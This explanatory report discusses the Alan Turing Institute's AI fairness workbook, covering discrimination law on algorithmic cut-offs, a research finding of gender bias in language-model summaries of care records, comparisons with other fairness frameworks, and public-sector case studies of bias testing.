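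Good intentions would not be a defence to a claim of direct discrimination. In the JFS case of 2009, the Supreme Court found that a Jewish school in London had directly discriminated by race when it gave priority to children it regarded as Jewish by descent. Lady Hale wrote that however benign the motives, "the law admits of no defence". Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, quote her to correct an assumption, common in American work, that direct discrimination by algorithms is rare or excusable. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argued that lawyers rely too heavily on indirect discrimination when algorithms are biased, and that some common forms of bias may be direct discrimination. If they are right, a team can't assume that it will always be able to justify a difference between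 groups.

Whether separate cut-offs are fair depends largely on why the model misses more disease on dark skin. If a score of 40 means the same risk for everyone, a lower cut-off for one group looks like favouring that group. But the model may underestimate the risk on dark skin because it learned from too few examples of dark skin, so that a score of 35 there means the same risk as 50 on light skin. In that case a single cut-off makes dark-skinned patients wait until they are at greater risk, and separate cut-offs would treat patients at the same risk alike.

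Sargeant and Magnusson use this distinction to define a metric, conditional estimation parity. The error for each person is ε = p̂ − p, the model's estimate of the risk minus the true risk. Among people with the same legitimate features, such as symptoms, the average error should be the same in every group: E[ε | group, legitimate features] = E[ε | legitimate features]. This metric is closer to what a court would care about than a raw gap in referrals, but a team could only approximate it because nobody can observe a patient's true risk.

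According to Weerts and colleagues, separate thresholds resemble quotas under European Union law. The EU's Court of Justice allows a preference for one group only between equally qualified candidates, and only if individual circumstances can override it. In contrast, they write that correcting a model that performs worse for one group is better seen as avoiding discrimination. The Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had to act.

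None of this binds a British court, and Sargeant and Magnusson found no UK legal guidance on using protected characteristics in automated decisions. However, according to the *Equality Act 2010 draft code of practice* (2026), service providers need not treat everybody the same way, and the Act permits proportionate positive action for groups with particular disadvantages or needs. It is unclear whether a separate cut-off would qualify as positive action.

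The workbook doesn't settle whether a team may use separate cut-offs for different groups. Its chapter on model design requires a team to apply every rule "universally and uniformly" to everyone affected, which seems to rule this out. But its appendix of technical methods includes "decoupled classifiers", which use a different model for each group, and the entry doesn't mention the legal risk.

Doing nothing is also risky, because a system that finds 95% of cases in one group and 70% in another could be indirectly discriminatory. Writing about EU employment law, Kelly-Lyth argues that an employer should use a less biased system if one is reasonably available and equally accurate. The safest first step is to retrain the model with more images of dark skin, as the developers in the workbook do. Lowering the cut-off for everyone would also avoid the legal problem, but it could produce more false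 positives. In the invented example, if the false positive rate rose from 10% to 15%, dermatologists would see 470 more healthy people for every 10,000 patients. Separate cut-offs should be the last option, and the team should get legal advice before using them.

### A Fairness Position Statement for the skin case

Once the team has chosen, it publishes a Fairness Position Statement, which sets out the metric and the reasons for it in plain language. One for the skin case, using the invented figures, might read:

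> This tool helps GPs decide which patients should see a skin specialist. Its most serious possible mistake is to miss a high-risk condition such as skin cancer, so the project team's main test of fairness is whether it finds these conditions equally often in people with lighter and darker skin (true positive rate parity). In testing, the tool found 90% of high-risk conditions in white patients, 95% in Black patients with lighter skin and 70% in Black patients with darker skin. These results are not good enough, so GPs will not use the tool until it finds at least 90% in every group, with no more than five percentage points between the highest and lowest. The team did not aim for equal referral rates, because high-risk conditions are more common in some groups than in others. For the same reason, a referral is more likely to be a false alarm for a Black patient (about 84 in 100) than for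 a white patient (50 in 100). The tool uses the same cut-off for everyone. The team will publish new results by skin type, ethnicity, sex and age every six months.

Leslie and colleagues require only the metric and the reasons for choosing it. The test results, the limit for launch and the explanation of the rejected metrics are additions to that requirement. Without them, patients could read a clear statement and still not know whether the tool works for people like them.

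### What about systems that write text?

Most of the workbook's metrics assume that a model gives a yes-or-no answer and that someone can later check whether it was right. A system that summarises a social worker's notes meets neither assumption, so it has no true positive rate in the ordinary sense. Counterfactual fairness is easier to adapt, because a team can change the person's sex in the notes and see whether the summary changes.

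Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics did this with real records in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He started with the records of 3,046 older people receiving care from a London council. He selected assessments of 200 to 500 words and used Meta's language model Llama 3 to tidy them and write a version of each with the person's sex changed. After discarding pairs that differed in other ways, he had 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019.

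Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women in tone, themes or choice of words. Gemma's showed the most. Gemma used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, although the original notes were equivalent. It described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once, and used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was "independent" despite her limitations. The differences arose mostly because Gemma left out or softened women's problems. Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses in all the summaries.

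The average differences were small, under 5% for physical-health words, but a council allocates care according to need, and a single missing diagnosis could affect someone's assessment. Rickman didn't test whether social workers made different decisions after reading the summaries. Llama 3 had also rewritten all the notes beforehand, which may have helped it summarise them consistently. According to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, so the figures may not apply to newer versions. The more lasting finding is that two models of similar size and age behaved very differently, so a council could find out how its chosen model behaves only by testing it.

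The test can't show how the models handle some of the cases where sex matters most, because Rickman removed notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. Changing the sex in those notes would have altered their meaning. The measuring tools can be biased too. Rickman dropped one program for scoring tone because it gave different scores to notes that were identical except for the person's sex.

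A council could combine this approach with the workbook's metrics. It could list the diagnoses and care needs in a sample of notes, count how many appear in the summaries, and compare these shares for men and women. Each share would be a true positive rate for text. The council could publish the rates in a Fairness Position Statement, with a minimum that the system must meet before social workers use it.

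## How does it compare with other fairness frameworks, and is there evidence that it works?

The workbook is one of many attempts to turn fairness into steps a project team can follow. Five others, all voluntary, are useful comparisons.

The shortest framework is the fairness tree from Aequitas, free software for checking a model's results for bias. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) reports that data scientists and policymakers tried the software on real projects before its release. Both groups complained that nothing connected the many metrics to their problem, so the researchers designed the tree with policymakers. The *Aequitas* page on PyPI, where programmers download the software, lists version 1.0.0. *Aequitas Flow* (2024) describes new tools for comparing ways to reduce bias. Carnegie Mellon University also has a pilot interactive tree. In *What is the Fairness Tree?*,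 Cheng advises anyone stuck on a question to follow both branches and choose the metric they prefer.

The Microsoft checklist dates from 2020. Michael Madaio, then at Carnegie Mellon, and three Microsoft researchers designed it with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. It covers a project from the first idea to the period after launch.

Special Publication 1270, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2022, divides bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, covers AI risks in general, including unfair bias. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

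IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published IEEE 7003-2024, its standard on algorithmic bias, in January 2025. Organisations that follow it keep a "bias profile", a running record of their decisions about bias.

The fairness assurance case is the framework most similar to the workbook. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method engineers use to argue that a system is safe. The team states a main claim, such as "this system is fair", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Christopher Burr and Michael Katell co-wrote both texts, which divide a project into nearly the same twelve stages.

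| Framework | What it covers | Who chooses the metric | What the team must publish | Who checks the work | What would stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workbook | The whole project and the institutions around it | The team, with expert advice | A Fairness Position Statement | The team, with comments from people affected | No limit in the template |
| Fairness tree | The choice of metric | Policymakers and data scientists | Nothing | Policymakers, before launch and regularly afterwards | A failed audit, if policymakers act on it |
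| Microsoft checklist | The whole project | The team, after consulting others | Nothing | The team | A harm the team can't reduce, if it decides to give up |
| NIST | The whole project and the organisation | The organisation | Nothing | Independent assessors, or staff who didn't build the system | Risk the organisation finds unacceptable |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | The system's whole life | The organisation | No set public statement; it keeps a bias profile | The organisation, or an assessor it hires | Limits the organisation sets |
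| Assurance case | The whole project, including effects on staff | The team, which must justify its choice | Nothing, though the method is meant for outside review | Anyone who can see the case | Limits the team must show it has set |

The workbook's main advantage is that, unlike the other frameworks compared here, it requires a team to publish a plain-language statement of which fairness metric it chose and why. An assurance case could give the public much more information, but only if the team shares it.

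The workbook has weaker provisions than NIST's framework for reviewing a system and halting its development. NIST's framework calls for regular assessments by people who didn't build the system, and for development to stop safely when the risk is unacceptable. The organisation still decides which risks are unacceptable, so this is a modest safeguard, but the workbook's template has no equivalent.

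Kaas and colleagues also consider fairness to staff, which the workbook mostly leaves out. They warn that a doctor who works with an AI system may be blamed for its mistakes or end up monitoring it without extra time or pay.

### Three ways to assess a hospital triage model

Suppose a hospital tests a model that identifies emergency patients who need a doctor immediately. The test uses past cases, including 200 men and 200 women who needed a doctor immediately. The model identifies 180 of these men (90%) and 148 of these women (74%).

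The fairness tree would give the team a metric within an hour or so. Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) prints the whole tree, which starts with a choice between equal representation and equal errors. A hospital would choose equal errors, then decide whether it trusts its labels (the records of which patients were really urgent) and whether the model helps people or punishes them. If it trusts the labels and the model helps people, the hospital would next decide whether it can help most of those in need or only a small fraction. Triage should reach most of them, so a team mainly concerned about those patients would compare false negative rates, the shares of urgent patients that the model misses.

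A team thinking of the hospital's few resuscitation beds might answer "a small fraction" and, following the tree, would compare true positive rates. The choice between true positive and false negative rates can change the result, even though the share found and the share missed always add up to 100%, because Aequitas divides one group's rate by the other's. Saleiro and colleagues give the "80% rule" as one possible tolerance, under which the result should be between 0.8 and 1.25. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.82 (74% / 90%) for true positives, which passes, and 2.6 (26% / 10%) for false negatives, which fails badly. In both cases, the model misses the same 52 urgent women and 20 urgent men.

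The tree has two other weaknesses here. Its branch for helpful systems leads only to metrics about people who miss out, on the assumption that a false alarm does no harm, but moving one patient up a waiting-room queue makes someone else wait longer. And if the team doesn't trust its labels, perhaps because doctors have been slower to treat women as urgent, the tree leads to counterfactual fairness, when finding a better label would often be more useful, as the healthcare-cost case showed.

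An assurance case would take much longer. The main claim might be that the model is fair to patients and staff, with supporting claims like these:

- The model finds urgent illness equally well in women and men. The evidence would be test results by sex.
- The labels reflect how ill patients really were. The evidence would be a review of sample records by doctors who hadn't treated those patients.
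- Nurses can overrule the model without being punished for it. The evidence would be a written policy and a log of how often they do so.
- Someone has the time and authority to withdraw the model. The evidence would be a named person and a limit agreed in advance.

Anyone reading the case could see that the test results contradict the first claim. The hospital would have to improve the model or explain why it was fair to miss more than twice as many women as men who needed urgent care.

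However, the quality of an assurance case depends on which claims the team thinks to include. Kaas and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. Its developers started with 476,000 patient records and used 42,000. They judged the models by overall accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for correct predictions expected by chance. Neither measure compares groups of patients. Both were defaults in the developers' software, and Kaas and colleagues write that an assurance case would need to justify that choice. They also call their map of fairness claims a proof of concept. The paper explains how to build a case but does not test whether building one makes a system fairer.

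With the workbook, the hospital would produce a Data Factsheet, a bias self-assessment and a Fairness Position Statement. The self-assessment is the most likely of the three methods to make the team question its labels early, because it starts during project planning. The statement might explain that the hospital compares missed cases because one can be fatal, but the hospital wouldn't have to publish the 10% and 26% figures.

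### One model, two metrics

Experts can reach different answers using the same decision tree, even though it looks objective. The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office wanted to offer social services instead of ordinary prosecution to people who kept returning with minor offences. Its staff could prepare plans for only about 150 people, so researchers built a model to predict who would return within six months.

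Saleiro and colleagues audited what appears to be the same model, although they don't name the city. They chose the false omission rate, the share of people the model left out who did come back. It was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, which suggested that the model was overlooking African Americans.

Two years later, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, rejected the false omission rate for the Los Angeles model, even though two of them had worked on the earlier paper. The model covered 415,614 people, of whom 18,374 returned, including 109 of the 150 it selected. Leaving out those 150 only lowers the share who returned from 4.42% to 4.40%. With so few places, the false omission rate mostly measures how often each group returns, regardless of whom the model selects.

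Rodolfa and colleagues used the true positive rate instead. By this measure, the model treated Black and white people about equally but under-selected Hispanic people. The choice of metric therefore changed which group seemed to need the most attention.

To make the correction, the researchers adjusted the cut-off for each group and kept the total at 150. The share of selected people who did return fell only slightly, from 72.7% to 70.7%, a difference of three people. The office could instead keep the original 150 and add 68 people from under-selected groups. This would take more staff time, but no one would lose a place.

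This is good evidence that choosing a metric carefully can change who gets help, but not that the help worked, because the office was still putting the system in place when the paper came out.

### Pilots and uptake

Much less is known about the workbook's effects. The Ministry of Justice, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office were among the bodies that helped with the pilots, according to Queen Mary University of London's report of the programme's launch in November 2023. Perini said at the launch that this work had helped the team see what organisations needed and what support the Turing could give them. Her colleague Smera Jayadeva said feedback from the pilot workshops was central to the programme's design.

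Neither the launch report nor the Alan Turing Institute's page about the programme includes measured results. They don't give the number of participants or report whether any team found a bias it would otherwise have missed or changed a system afterwards. Leslie and colleagues don't describe what the Information Commissioner's Office found when it helped to test the activities. The pilots are therefore evidence that the authors listened to users, but they don't show that the workbook makes systems fairer.

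A proper test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could plant biases in a model, give it to several teams, let half of them use the workbook, and count how many of the biases each team found. They could then follow real projects to see which problems the teams fixed.

Speakers at the launch also described obstacles to uptake. Claire Lesko of the Equality and Human Rights Commission said that some local authorities hadn't realised at first that they were using AI. A council in that position would not start a bias self-assessment. Her colleague Robert Bancroft said that public bodies mostly considered equality as part of their data protection impact assessments, which the law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. Adding the workbook's questions to those assessments might reach more teams than a separate exercise.

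### What happened when public bodies tested for bias

Some organisations have tested for bias without the workbook, and their experience shows what a test can and can't achieve.

Saleiro and colleagues checked a model that predicted which HIV patients would drop out of care at a clinic in a large US city. The clinic could give extra support to about a tenth of its patients. Among those the model didn't select for support, 8.6% of white patients and 7.2% of African American patients dropped out, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. Rules meant to imitate the clinicians' judgement produced a gap of 3.0 points. A team that checked only the model would have found a bias and might have abandoned the model for something worse. The researchers were auditing their own model, so an independent check would be more convincing. Still, comparing a new system with current practice is a good idea, and a Fairness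 Position Statement doesn't require it.

Amsterdam developed a model to find welfare applications that needed investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, it used 15 pieces of data about each application, and an employee then checked the ones it picked out. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city revised the model after early tests showed bias, then scrapped it after a live pilot showed that some biases remained, including one against women. It is unclear whether the project team used the city's Fairness Handbook, which advises teams to decide in advance what policymakers should do about bad results.

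The UK's Department for Work and Pensions also found differences between groups, but it kept its model. The model flags possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The department's fairness analysis, completed in February 2024, found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It didn't cover race, sex, sexual orientation, religion, pregnancy or gender reassignment. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, and Robert Booth reported on it in the *Guardian* in December 2024.

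The gaps may reflect real differences in fraud. The department concluded that there was no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because an official always made the final decision. But relying on the official is risky, as South Wales Police learned in the Bridges case. An official also sees only the claims the model selects, so a careful final decision can't undo the delay for someone who should never have been investigated.

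A Fairness Position Statement would have required the department to explain its choice of metric publicly, without waiting for a charity to ask. The department might still have withheld the details, which it argued could help fraudsters avoid detection. The workbook has no specific advice on what a fraud team should publish in that situation.

### Can self-assessment become paperwork?

The main criticism of frameworks like the workbook is that a team can fill in every form without changing anything. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) notes that more than 80 guides to AI ethics existed by mid-2019, but there were very few systems for checking whether anyone followed them. This allows "ethics washing", in which an organisation uses ethical language to look responsible.

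Morley and colleagues also surveyed 54 people who worked with AI, including ten from mainly public sector organisations, and interviewed six. Of those surveyed, 91% thought it very important to design AI ethically, but fewer than two-thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think through the issues. Only 13% thought senior executives should share responsibility. The researchers recruited through social media and mailing lists, so people interested in ethics were probably overrepresented. If even these people lacked time and support, another worksheet is unlikely to help much by itself.

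The practitioners who worked on the Microsoft checklist had a similar worry about box-ticking. Madaio and his co-authors concluded that a checklist should fit into how a team already works and have the organisation's support. They also found that a checklist can help an employee who is already worried about fairness, because raising the issue becomes part of the process rather than depending on that person's courage.

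The best argument for the workbook is that its exercises bring technical staff, managers and front-line workers together to discuss who could lose out, and its public statement gives patients or claimants a specific choice to challenge. In *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument for assurance cases. They warn that an organisation can treat a risk assessment as a compliance task for one expert, and they want people outside the team to be able to question the evidence.

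The defence is plausible, but it depends on someone outside the team having the information and the power to respond. Colleagues who all want to launch on time may not voice much disagreement. The workbook also doesn't require the team to answer objections to its public statement. A department could fix much of this by publishing its results, setting a deadline for replying to complaints, and giving someone outside the project the authority to delay the launch.
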